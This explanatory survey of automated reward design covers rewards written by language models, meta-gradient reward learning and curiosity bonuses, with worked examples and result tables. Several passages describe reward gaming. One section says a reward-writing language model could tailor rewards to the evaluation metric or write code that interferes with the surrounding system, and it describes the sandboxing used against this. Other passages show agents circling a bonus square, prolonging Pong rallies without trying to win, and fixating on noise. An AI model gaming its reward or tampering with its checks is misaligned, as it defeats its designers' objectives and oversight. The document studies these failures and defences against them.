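Before language models, a person had to supply the pieces of the reward, or at least the inputs and operations from which evolution could build one. Language models removed much of that work because they can write a reward function directly as code. In Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2023, a language model gets a description of the task and of what can be observed in the environment. It writes a batch of reward functions, and an agent trains on each. The model then gets the best function back with feedback from training and writes an improved batch.

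Later systems differ mainly in what the writer learns from each trial. *REvolve* (2024) bases its fitness score on human feedback, whereas Eureka's feedback is automatic. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *R2E* that Eureka carries forward only the best reward from the latest round, so it can lose a good design after one bad round. Their system keeps the five best rewards from the entire search and writes sixteen new ones per round using three different prompts. The "Explorer" prompt is for unfamiliar designs, the "Guardian" prompt is for careful repairs to the current best reward, and the "Evolver" prompt is for combining two good rewards. The system uses the Explorer prompt more in early rounds and the other two more in later rounds.

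On six robot tasks, Chang and colleagues measured performance on a scale where 0 is training on a bare success signal and 1 is training on a reward written by human experts. Eureka averaged 1.46 and the new system 2.49, with the same language model for both. Much of that lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The experts' reward led to a raw score of only 0.123 there, so the new system's perfect 1.0 counts as more than 8 on the scale. Without this task, the averages would be about 1.13 and 1.36, still above the experts' 1 but by much less.

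Training an agent for every candidate reward is slow, so *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) runs faster tests first. The task is for a robot to cross a crowd. Each candidate must first rank stored recordings of robots in much the same order as a fixed rule that puts success above progress and progress above collision. This test takes minutes and requires no training. Short training runs follow, then a few full ones. At first the language model receives only a measure of how well each candidate's ranking agreed with the rule. Later it receives the raw success, collision and timeout figures, so it can fix a specific weakness.

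Among people who moved unpredictably, the robot reached its goal in 93.2% of runs, compared with 89.4% for a strong earlier method with a hand-designed reward and 86.7% for Eureka. Eureka's result shows that automatic search does not always beat a person. Collisions fell from 7.9% with the hand-designed reward to 4.5%, but the share of time the robot spent intruding on people's space rose from 4.2 to 7.7 (lower is better). Intrusion also rose with the rewards from Eureka and another automatic method. Zhao and colleagues list this measure as secondary, though people near the robot might consider it more important.

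### What stops a reward from exploiting the score

In all these systems the agent trains on the candidate reward and has no direct access to the evaluation score. Chang and colleagues state that they use their task metric only to select rewards. But the language model does receive the scores, so it could tailor the rewards it writes to the metric. Its code could also interfere with the surrounding system.

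Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, guard against this second danger. They use a language model to write rewards for training a smaller one on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Before using a reward, the system rejects code that imports anything outside a short list, runs the remaining code with most built-in functions removed, and checks that it returns numbers in the right form. Training always includes three hand-written rewards for correct answers and format, which generated code cannot replace.

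These checks stop tampering, but a reward that looks harmless can still train the wrong behavior. With the three fixed rewards alone, the trained model's F1 score, which falls with both wrong and missing answers, was 0.609. When the experimenters added five randomly drawn rewards, it fell to 0.047. The best combination from the search reached 0.795.

That last figure is probably inflated by luck, because Ahmadi and colleagues ranked all fifty candidates on the same 1,319 test questions that they used for the final result. Retraining the winner with three random seeds gave an average of 0.785, but this only accounts for luck in training, not luck with the questions. A gain of 0.19 is too large to be explained by such luck, though small differences between the top rewards may well be noise. The usual remedy is a validation split, in which the search chooses rewards on one set of problems and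 the researchers report results on another.

### A reward-writer that learns from its trials

Eureka includes the scores of earlier rewards in its language model's prompt but does not update the model's parameters. Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning (DERL), the system by Cheng and colleagues that combines a few measurements into a reward formula, also trains the model that writes the formula.

The writer, or proposer, is a language model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. It can produce only the names of the measurements, numbers, parentheses and arithmetic operators. In each round it writes eight formulas, and the score of each, $v_i$, is its agent's success rate on the fifth of the training tasks held back for this purpose. The proposer then learns from

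$$A_i = \frac{v_i - \bar{v}}{\sigma_v},$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the eight scores and $\sigma_v$ their standard deviation. Training makes formulas with positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. A formula that does not run, say because a parenthesis is missing, scores 0. Once the search is over, a new agent trains with the chosen reward on all the training tasks, and only this agent takes the final test.

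Cheng and colleagues call the measurements primitives. For tasks in a simulated world, $g_1$ is task success (1 or 0), and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are the average step scores for the three thirds of a run. The agent labels each action as, for example, planning or exploration, and the step score comes from a simple text-matching rule that checks whether the action fits the label.

DERL comes in two versions. DERL-base searches for a single reward and trains an agent on each candidate, always from the same untrained starting point. DERL-full divides training into rounds, tries eight rewards in each, and starts the next round from the best agent so far. This produces a sequence of rewards, which the final agent trains on in order.

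Cheng and colleagues tested both on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with six task types. In the hardest test, the search and training used four types and the evaluation used the other two. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four runs. The figures for RLVMR, a hand-designed method, come from an earlier paper and may not be averaged this way.

| Training reward | Familiar tasks | Familiar types, new objects | Held-out types |
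|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 76.6 | 71.1 | 29.7 |
| Average of the four primitives | 88.1 | 85.4 | 30.5 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 87.9 | 56.3 |
| DERL-base | 91.0 | 89.1 | 65.0 |
| DERL-full | 91.8 | 88.3 | 76.4 |

On familiar types of task, the plain average does nearly as well as the searched rewards, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of DERL-base. On held-out types, the average hardly beats training on task success alone, while the searched rewards, which combine the same measurements differently, score more than twice as high. Compared with training on the designer's own score, then, the searched rewards preserve the objective when the task types change. The average probably fails because it gives task success a weight of only one quarter, so an agent can earn up to 0.75 for well-labelled steps without finishing anything.

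The designer's own score is harder to beat in mathematics, where checking the final answer already works well. The primitives here are a correct final answer ($g_1$), an answer in the required box ($g_2$), markers such as "Step 1" ($g_3$), and the correct answer anywhere in the text ($g_4$). After training on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems together, the results in percent were:

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH |
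|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 82.6 | 58.8 |
| Correct answer plus format | 86.4 | 55.9 |
| Average of the four primitives | 86.5 | 55.8 |
| DERL-base | 87.0 | 60.2 |
| DERL-full | 87.6 | 60.2 |

Averaging the primitives raised the score on easy problems and lowered it on hard ones. When the model trained on MATH alone, the drop on MATH was larger, from 59.1 to 54.9. Cheng and colleagues think the model learned neat formatting at the expense of some reasoning. The rewards found by search avoided this loss, but they improved the MATH score by less than two points over the plain correct-answer reward.

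Training the proposer worked better than other searches with as many trials. On GSM8K with a smaller agent, the correct-answer reward led to 75.8% accuracy, the best random formula from the untrained proposer to 76.5%, GPT-4o prompted in the style of Eureka to 77.2%, and DERL-base to 79.2%. Over seven rounds, the average quality of DERL's proposals also rose from 75.1% to 78.3%, while GPT-4o's stayed flat, even though DERL's proposer is a far smaller model. DERL-base still needed between 40 and 128 complete training runs in the main experiments, though on GSM8K half as many per round worked just as well.

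Much of what the proposer learns is how to avoid bad formulas. In one ALFWorld run, the average validation score rose from 0.44 to 0.87 in four rounds, mostly because the proposer stopped writing formulas that failed to run or punished success. It had much less information for choosing between formulas that worked. In the fourth round it wrote the same formula three times, and the resulting agents scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879.

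To test whether the search could cope with a misleading primitive, Cheng and colleagues also replaced $g_2$ with its negative, so that adding it to a reward would punish correct formatting. The proposer had no information about the change except the scores. It learned to give the reversed primitive a negative weight, which turned the punishment back into a reward. The final agent scored 77.8%, better than with the correct-answer reward but slightly worse than the 78.4% it reached when the experimenters removed the primitive.

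The search can choose between a positive and a negative sign only where the sign affects the score. The formula that DERL produced three times gives a small positive weight to good steps in the last third of a run. Another formula from the same round subtracts a third of that measurement, and its agent scored 0.898. The same formula had scored 0.859 two rounds earlier. Whether the reward encouraged or penalised good late steps therefore made no detectable difference on the validation tasks, and the search had no basis for choosing between the two.

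## Reward functions learned by gradient through the agent's own learning

For each parameter of the reward, a gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the designer's objective. The scores that guide an evolutionary or program search do not show which part of the reward to change. To use a gradient, however, the designer must know how the agent turns reward into behaviour, and usually must be able to differentiate that process.

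### The meta-gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and η for the reward's. $J^{in}$ is the intrinsic return of a policy, and $J^{ex}$ is its return by the designer's objective. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The agent takes one learning step on the intrinsic reward, $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J^{in}(\theta)$, where α is the step size. Because $J^{in}$ depends on η, so does θ′.
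2. The designer measures $J^{ex}(\theta')$, the return of the new policy.
3. The chain rule carries the result back to the reward's parameters:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{ex}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The meta-gradient is the effect of a small change in the new policy on the designer's return, multiplied by the effect of a small change in the reward on the new policy. The outer loop moves η a small step along this gradient.

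Suppose an agent chooses once between actions a and b. Its policy has one parameter for each action, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, and the agent picks a with probability $p = \sigma(\theta_a - \theta_b)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Both parameters start at zero, so p starts at one half. The designer's reward is 1 for a and 0 for b, while the agent trains on intrinsic rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$.

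The agent's expected intrinsic reward is $p\,r_a + (1-p)\,r_b$. Its slope is $p(1-p)(r_a - r_b)$ with respect to $\theta_a$ and minus that with respect to $\theta_b$. At p = ½, one exact step of size 1 therefore moves $\theta_a$ to $(r_a - r_b)/4$ and $\theta_b$ to $-(r_a - r_b)/4$, and the new chance of picking a is

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_a - r_b}{2}\right).$$

The designer's return is p′. Its slope is $p'(1-p')/2$ with respect to $r_a$ and the negative of that with respect to $r_b$. If the two intrinsic rewards start equal, the slopes are +0.125 and −0.125, so the outer loop raises $r_a$ and lowers $r_b$ by the same amount.

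Only the difference between the rewards matters here. Rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same policy as rewards of 101 and 100, so the outer loop does not constrain their overall level. The level would matter in a task where the agent can prolong an episode, because a constant bonus on every step would reward it for doing so.

The outer loop keeps widening the difference between the rewards, since a larger difference always brings p′ closer to 1. If the rewards must lie between −1 and 1, it stops at those limits, where p′ is 0.73. This is higher than the 0.62 from one step on the designer's own reward because the learned reward acts as a larger step size.

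For a small step, the calculation has a simple geometric meaning:

$$J^{ex}(\theta') \approx J^{ex}(\theta) + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta J^{ex} \cdot \nabla_\theta J^{in}.$$

A reward helps to the extent that it pushes the policy in the same direction as the designer's own reward would. In the example, the dot product of the two gradients is $(r_a - r_b)/8$, which again has slopes of ±0.125. In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) train a reward directly on this dot product, minus a penalty on the length of the intrinsic gradient. They argue that aligning the two gradients keeps the best policy unchanged. That seems too strong. Agreement at the agent's current policy is evidence that the next step is a good one, but the gradients could point in different directions at a later policy.

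### A gradient through planning

The first algorithm of this kind to improve a reward during an agent's lifetime worked on agents that plan. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis used an agent that scores each action by looking a fixed number of steps ahead in its model of the world, and favours actions with high scores. Since planning turns a reward function into behaviour, they could treat the reward's parameters as policy parameters.

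Sorg and colleagues needed the gradient of each action's score with respect to the reward parameters. It equals the gradient of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected gradient along the planned continuation, so the agent can compute it while planning. After every action, the agent adjusts its reward parameters in proportion to the designer's reward it just received, giving recent actions the most credit. Sorg and colleagues proved that, under conditions that include a fixed model, the reward converges to a stable point, typically a local optimum of the designer's return.

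They tested the algorithm on a small foraging grid where the agent could see the worm. As in their planning-depth experiment, only agents with too little lookahead gained from a different reward. When the reward had a separate entry for every situation and action, even the shallowest planner eventually reached the best possible return. With a more compact reward, based on how recently the agent had visited places and taken actions, planners of depth three to five reached that return faster, but shallower ones fell short of it.

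In another test the agents planned with a faulty model that left out the walls between corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, yet the agents still reached the best return. The reason is that a flexible reward can cancel a model's errors. Choose any set of action scores C(o, a) that leads to good behaviour, where o is what the agent observes. The reward

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_{a'} C(o',a')$$

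makes unlimited planning with the model T reproduce those scores exactly. T appears in the formula, however, so the reward suits that particular model. If someone later corrected the model and kept the reward, the agent's scores would be wrong again.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents whose policies are neural networks that learn from experience. Their algorithm, LIRPG, trains the policy on $r^{ex} + \lambda r^{in}$, the game's own reward plus a weighted intrinsic one. A second network computes $r^{in}$ and trains on the game's reward alone. For an action taken at time t, the second factor of the chain rule is

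$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r^{in}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In the formula, raising the reward at step i makes the actions before it more likely, with a smaller effect on earlier actions. The first factor requires an episode played with the new policy. To avoid playing one, LIRPG reuses the old episode and weights each action by how much more or less likely the update made it.

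On each of 15 Atari games, agents with a learned reward outscored agents with the game's reward alone, by more than ten percent on nine of them. On all but two games, they also beat agents with a constant bonus for staying alive. These results probably overstate the method's advantage, because the experimenters tried up to 24 combinations of two extra settings for each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their standard settings.

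The tests on simulated walking and running bodies are cleaner because they involved no tuning for individual tasks. The agent received the designer's reward only once every 20 steps, as an accumulated sum. Adding the learned reward, which was available on every step, improved performance on four of the five bodies and hurt it on the four-legged "ant". In a further test, a policy trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards together on three bodies, worse on one and better on one, so the learned reward contained much of the information in the designer's reward.

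Because LIRPG changes the reward while the policy improves, its final reward is adapted to an agent that is already skilled. In the two-action example, if the agent picks a with probability p and the two rewards are equal, the slope of the designer's return with respect to $r_a$ is $2p^2(1-p)^2$. This is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0002 at p = 0.99. Once the agent rarely picks b, the outer loop hardly changes the reward for b, even if that reward is badly wrong. A new agent trained on this reward from scratch would try b half the time at first.

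Rewards chosen by an expert can depend on the learner's stage too. In one method from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), an expert repeatedly redesigns the reward to suit the learner's current policy, so the rewards differ between learners with different starting policies and between early and late training. There is little reason to expect the final reward alone to train a new agent as well as the whole sequence would.

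### Rewards for a whole lifetime

The whole-lifetime method of Zheng and colleagues avoids this problem, because the same reward function has to serve an agent from its random start to the end of its training. The outer loop also measures something different. LIRPG scores the next policy by its return within an episode, while the later method uses the designer's return over all remaining episodes, $G_t^{life}$:

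$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, G_t^{life}\; \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\; \nabla_\eta \theta_t \,\big].$$

The policy parameters $\theta_t$ depend on the learned reward through every earlier update, and a lifetime can contain thousands of updates. Computing the gradient through all of them is infeasible, so the method computes it through five at a time. A separate network, the lifetime value function, estimates how much of the designer's reward the agent will collect after those updates.

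Zheng and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds.

| World | Episodes per lifetime | What the agent faces | What the learned reward encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | Four rooms and one invisible goal, which stays in place for the lifetime | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight back to it |
| Random ABC | 50 | Objects A, B and C, with fixed payoffs drawn from −1 to 1, −0.5 to 0, and 0 to 0.5 | Trying A and C, then repeating the better one; avoiding B |
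| Key-Box | 5,000 | Boxes with the same ranges of payoffs, which open only after the agent picks up a key; everything moves between episodes | Fetching the key, then finding a good box |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | A and C pay 1 and −1 and swap every 250 episodes; B pays −0.5 | Repeating the good object, then acting less predictably just before a swap |

In Random ABC, object A gives an average reward of 0 and object C gives 0.25, so an agent that considered one episode at a time would always choose C. If it tries both and then keeps choosing the better one, its average reward rises to about 0.40 per episode, which soon makes up for the reward lost on average by trying A. The learned reward produced this behaviour. In a lifetime where A gave 0.2 and C gave 0.1, it favoured A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third. The agent's policy has no memory from one episode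 to the next, but the reward network does, so it could steer the agent to the untried object.

In Key-Box, where the key gives no reward, agents trained on the designer's reward never learned to open a box. Agents with the learned reward came close to the best exploration strategy, although the world has more than three billion states, too many for an agent to visit in one lifetime.

These rewards had no hand-written novelty bonus. In Empty Rooms, curiosity emerged because it helped agents find the goal, and it stopped once they had found it because each lifetime had only one goal. Two standard hand-written curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration after that point, which hindered the agents. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the hand-written bonuses carried nothing over from earlier lifetimes, while the learned reward had been trained for 200,000 outer updates, each averaged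 over 64 parallel lifetimes. But it does show that an outer loop can learn when curiosity should end in a family of similar worlds.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. A reward network given only the current step, not the lifetime history, performed much worse. Replacing the lifetime return with the return of a single episode hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms. An episode spent on testing A may end with a loss, and an outer loop that optimizes only that episode's return will learn rewards that discourage the test.

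### New actions and new learning algorithms

A designer with experience from many agent lifetimes could carry over a policy instead of a reward. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with two that do this. RL² trains a network with memory that keeps adapting its behaviour throughout a lifetime, and MAML trains a starting policy that improves after a few learning steps. The learned reward did better than MAML. When nothing about the agent changed, it did worse than RL², whose agents could navigate from the first step. Agents with the learned reward began with random movements but eventually reached a similar level.

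The ranking changed when Zheng and colleagues altered the agent. They took the reward learned in Random ABC and used it to train three kinds of new agent:

- For agents with permuted actions, "left" moved right, "up" moved down, and vice versa. The reward still taught them the task. Policies from RL² and MAML performed poorly, because they had learned which action to take under the old meanings.
- Agents with extended actions could also move diagonally in four directions. The reward worked for them too, but the old policies had no outputs for the new moves.
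- The third kind used Q-learning instead of the original actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy directly with the help of a value function. The reward still helped, whereas a policy from RL² or MAML cannot simply be handed to a different learning algorithm.

The reward carries over to a changed agent because it depends on changes in the agent's situation, such as arriving at object A, and not on the action that caused them. Zheng and colleagues describe this as knowledge of "what to do", whereas a policy contains knowledge of "how to do" it. The results support the claim that the learned reward preserves the designer's objective when the agent changes, but the tests used one small room where the objects' payoffs still came from the same ranges.

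Researchers have also used meta-gradients to learn more than the reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) learned an entire update rule in toy worlds and found that it also worked on Atari games. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), a successor to that rule, from *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), can match or surpass human-designed rules on Atari and two other game benchmarks.

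### Looking past the next few updates

The lifetime value function corrects a short-sighted objective, but the gradient is still truncated. Suppose a reward in the first episode changes the policy in a way that affects what the agent learns fifty updates later. The value function may well predict the designer's return at that later time, but the gradient through five updates omits the path from the early reward to the later policy. The outer loop therefore doesn't account for that effect when it updates the reward function.

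*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the resulting bias in methods that train over many lifetimes but differentiate through only a few steps. In the experiments of *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022), differentiating through more steps reduced bias but made the gradient estimates very noisy. It also takes more memory, because the computer has to store every intermediate policy.

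Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, avoid the path altogether. They let the agent train until its policy stops changing and then differentiate at that end point. Let Δ(θ, φ) be the agent's update when its policy has parameters θ and its reward has parameters φ. Training has converged at θ* when Δ(θ*, φ) = 0. If φ changes slightly, θ* must move so that the update stays at zero, which gives

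$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta^*}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \phi}.$$

The designer multiplies this by the gradient of $J^{ex}$ at θ* to get the meta-gradient. The calculation needs only the final policy, not the updates that led to it. Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse because an exact inverse would take too much computation for large networks.

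However, training must have an end point, and that end point must depend smoothly on the reward. In the two-action example, an agent that trains forever with any $r_a > r_b$ approaches choosing a every time, and raising $r_a$ does not change that limit. A common solution is to add a bonus for keeping the policy random, with weight τ. Training then ends at $p = \sigma((r_a - r_b)/\tau)$, and at equal rewards the slopes of $p$ with respect to $r_a$ and $r_b$ are ±1/(4τ), or ±0.25 for τ = 1. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses this kind of bonus and likewise evaluates the designer's objective at the inner loop's optimum instead of after one step.

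Gupta and colleagues use their method, BARFI, to limit the damage from a badly chosen bonus. The designer supplies their objective as a primary reward, along with a hand-written bonus that may not help. BARFI learns how heavily to weight the two in each state and adds a third term, which it also learns. It learns the agent's discount factor too, with a penalty for high values. This favours rewards that let the agent tell whether an action was good without looking far ahead.

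The table compares BARFI with simply adding the bonus to the primary reward. In CartPole the agent balances a pole, and 500 is a perfect score. In MountainCar it drives an underpowered car out of a valley, and scores close to 1 are best.

| Task and bonus | Bonus simply added | BARFI |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, bonus for copying a good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, bonus for copying a bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 |
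| MountainCar, bonus for copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, bonus for high speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

When the bonus was well designed, BARFI brought no benefit on these tasks and performed slightly worse on CartPole. It did help when the bonus was misguided. In a grid world, reaching the designer's goal earned 100, but the bonus gave 50 for each visit to the central square, which can lead an agent to circle there and never finish. BARFI prevented this by learning to penalise entering the centre.

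The evidence supports the claim that the outer loop corrects a harmful bonus when the harm shows up in the primary reward in the training environment, provided that the inner loop converges. This is training preservation, a narrower guarantee than the one Gupta and colleagues claim, which is that their method ensures the agent will not pick up unintended behaviour. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts both LIRPG and BARFI in the same class of guarantee as an earlier two-level method for which it records "no preservation theorem".

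### Treating the learner as a black box

All these methods need derivatives of the agent's learning or planning. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) avoids them by treating the reward function as a second agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives the first agent, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the first agent's return over a lifetime. The first agent's learning is part of the second agent's unpredictable environment, so the first agent can use any learning algorithm, including one that can't be differentiated. However, the training signal may be noisier, because it contains no information about how a given reward changed the policy.

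In a test of the method, a simulated robot arm had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn each task. During the outer loop's training, the designer's objective was a detailed hand-written reward for progress, but the reward network's only input was whether the arm had succeeded. On reaching for a point, closing a door and pressing a button, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents that trained directly on the detailed reward. Agents that trained on success alone made little or no progress. The learned reward kept its advantage when the door, button or target was in a new position.

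A harder test used ten types of task to train the reward and five others to evaluate it. The reward still improved agents that started from random policies, but they succeeded considerably less often on the new types than on the training types.

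## Curiosity rewards and what they make an agent pursue

A meta-gradient changes a reward in whatever direction raises the designer's return. A hand-written curiosity formula lacks this correction, and its rewards change only because the agent's model of the world learns. As it learns, familiar situations earn less, so the agent is drawn to unfamiliar ones. Whether this helps the designer depends on where those unfamiliar situations are.

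### Four measures of novelty

The simplest measure is a count of visits. An agent that has been in a state n times earns 1/√n there, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This works on a small grid, but in a video game the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. A pseudo-count replaces n with an estimate from a density model, which learns how probable each screen is. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, write it as

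$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho},$$

where ρ is the screen's probability before the model trains on it and ρ′ its probability afterwards. If one viewing raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94 and the bonus 0.72. A familiar screen barely moves the estimate, so its pseudo-count is high and its bonus low.

Another measure is how badly the agent predicts what happens next. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes a controller that earns reward whenever its world model is wrong. The model learns from its mistakes, the reward dries up, and the controller gets "bored" and moves on. Schmidhuber (2010) dates this version to 1990. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, made it work on video images with the reward

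$$r^i = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s') - \phi(s')\big\|^2.$$

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers, or features, that a network extracts from the next screen, $\hat\phi(s')$ is the agent's prediction of them, and η scales the reward. Suppose η = 1 and the true features are (1, 0). If the agent predicts (0.5, 0.5), it earns a reward of 0.25. After more practice it predicts (0.9, 0.1) and earns 0.01.

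*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, which computes a reward from two networks without predicting the future. One network, f, has random parameters that never change. The second, $\hat f$, is trained to copy f's output on the screens the agent visits, and the reward is the copying error, $\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\|^2$. If f gives (0.3, −0.8) for a screen and the untrained copy gives (0.1, 0), the reward is 0.68. Once the copy gives (0.28, −0.75), the reward is about 0.003. The output of f is an arbitrary target, which the copy matches well on familiar screens and badly on new ones.

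Learning progress rewards a fall in error instead of the error itself. In the version from *Beyond Noisy-TVs*,

$$r^i = g(o,a) - \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the logarithm of the world model's current squared error and g is a second network's estimate of what that logarithm was before the model's last update. If the error falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the agent earns log 2, about 0.69. If the error stays at 0.04, it earns nothing.

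| Reward | Fixed by a person | Learned from the agent's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | The rule 1/√n | The counts, or the density model |
| Prediction error | The error formula and the task that trains the features | The features and the predictions |
| RND | The error formula and the choice of a random, frozen target | The copy of the target |
| Learning progress | The subtraction | The world model and the estimate of its earlier error |

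Two agents with the same formula and the same weight β can still pursue different things, because they have had different experience.

### When novelty lies on the way to the goal

Curiosity helps most when the task reward is so rare that an ordinary agent never finds it. Pathak and colleagues put agents in a nine-room map of the video game Doom, with a single reward for finding a vest, and ran each method three times. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, training on the task reward alone never succeeded, and adding curiosity raised the score to 100%. From 350 steps away, the curious agent solved the task in two of its three runs. The agent had to learn to use the corridors to find new rooms, one of which held the vest.

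In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only for evaluation. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of +1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

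The curious agents that used learned features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those that used features from a random network did so in 70%. In Breakout, hitting bricks creates patterns the agent has not seen, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so curiosity alone led the agent to score points and stay alive. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

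But random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than it. When curiosity drove both players in two-player Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned. The agents played skilfully, but neither was trying to win. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits many games because designers lay out new sights and challenges to lead players onward. If so, curiosity and score agree because of how people built the games, and there is no guarantee that curiosity would match the designer's objective in a warehouse or an office.

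### The noisy TV

Some things stay unpredictable however long the agent studies them. Suppose a feature is 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. The best prediction is 0.5, so with η = 1 the agent keeps earning 0.125 per toss. The reward therefore favors watching the coin over a well-learned situation that earns 0.01. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent stays in front of a screen of static. Schmidhuber had already described the flaw in 1991.

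Burda and colleagues' RND paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little experience, real randomness, a model that cannot represent the pattern, and training that fails to find the best prediction. Only the first reflects novelty, but the reward is the same whatever the cause. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) has examples of a weak model helping and hurting. In one Atari game, the model predicted resurfacing poorly, so resurfacing earned a large bonus and the agent learned to do it at the right time. In Q*bert, the game changed so sharply that the model could not keep up. Nearly every state then earned the same bonus, and the agent scored lower than it did without a bonus.

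The large-scale study tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Without the television, agents with a curiosity reward and a reward at the goal typically reached the goal every time, while agents with only the goal reward never reached it. Adding the television drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

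Randomness in the effects of an agent's own actions can also attract it. In the RND experiments, the Atari emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard precaution against memorised play. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a prediction-error bonus went back and forth between two rooms because, near the boundary, it could never predict whether one more step would take it across. It scored 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

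### Filtering the noise, or rewarding progress

Pathak and colleagues' features filter out some of the noise. A network learns them by predicting the agent's action from the screens before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with this prediction, so the network isn't trained to record them. When static filled 40% of the image, the agent with these features still got a perfect score, while one that predicted raw pixels struggled. But the features filter out only noise that the agent doesn't influence. If the agent can change the channel on a TV, a new picture is evidence of which action it took, and the features may well record it.

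Another repair subtracts an estimate of the irreducible noise, Σ, from the prediction error:

$$r^i = \|s' - f(s,a)\|^2 - \lambda\,\Sigma(s,a).$$

For the coin, with λ = 1, this gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. However, the agent has to learn Σ, and until it has, it still favours the coin. In a test on images of handwritten digits, this method took about 400 steps to stop rewarding both a fixed transition and a random one, compared with about 150 for learning progress.

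RND avoids the coin problem because its prediction target is fixed for each observation, so heads and tails both become familiar. Endless static is harder for RND because every frame is new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* compared the repairs in a version of the MountainCar driving task. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

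| Curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |

Learned features gave almost no protection against noise that the agent could trigger. Learning progress held up best, but its result with noise has a margin of ±14.6, so its lead over disagreement could be due to chance. Without noise, two of the other methods explored more. Computing the disagreement reward requires several world models, while learning progress requires one world model and one network to estimate past error.

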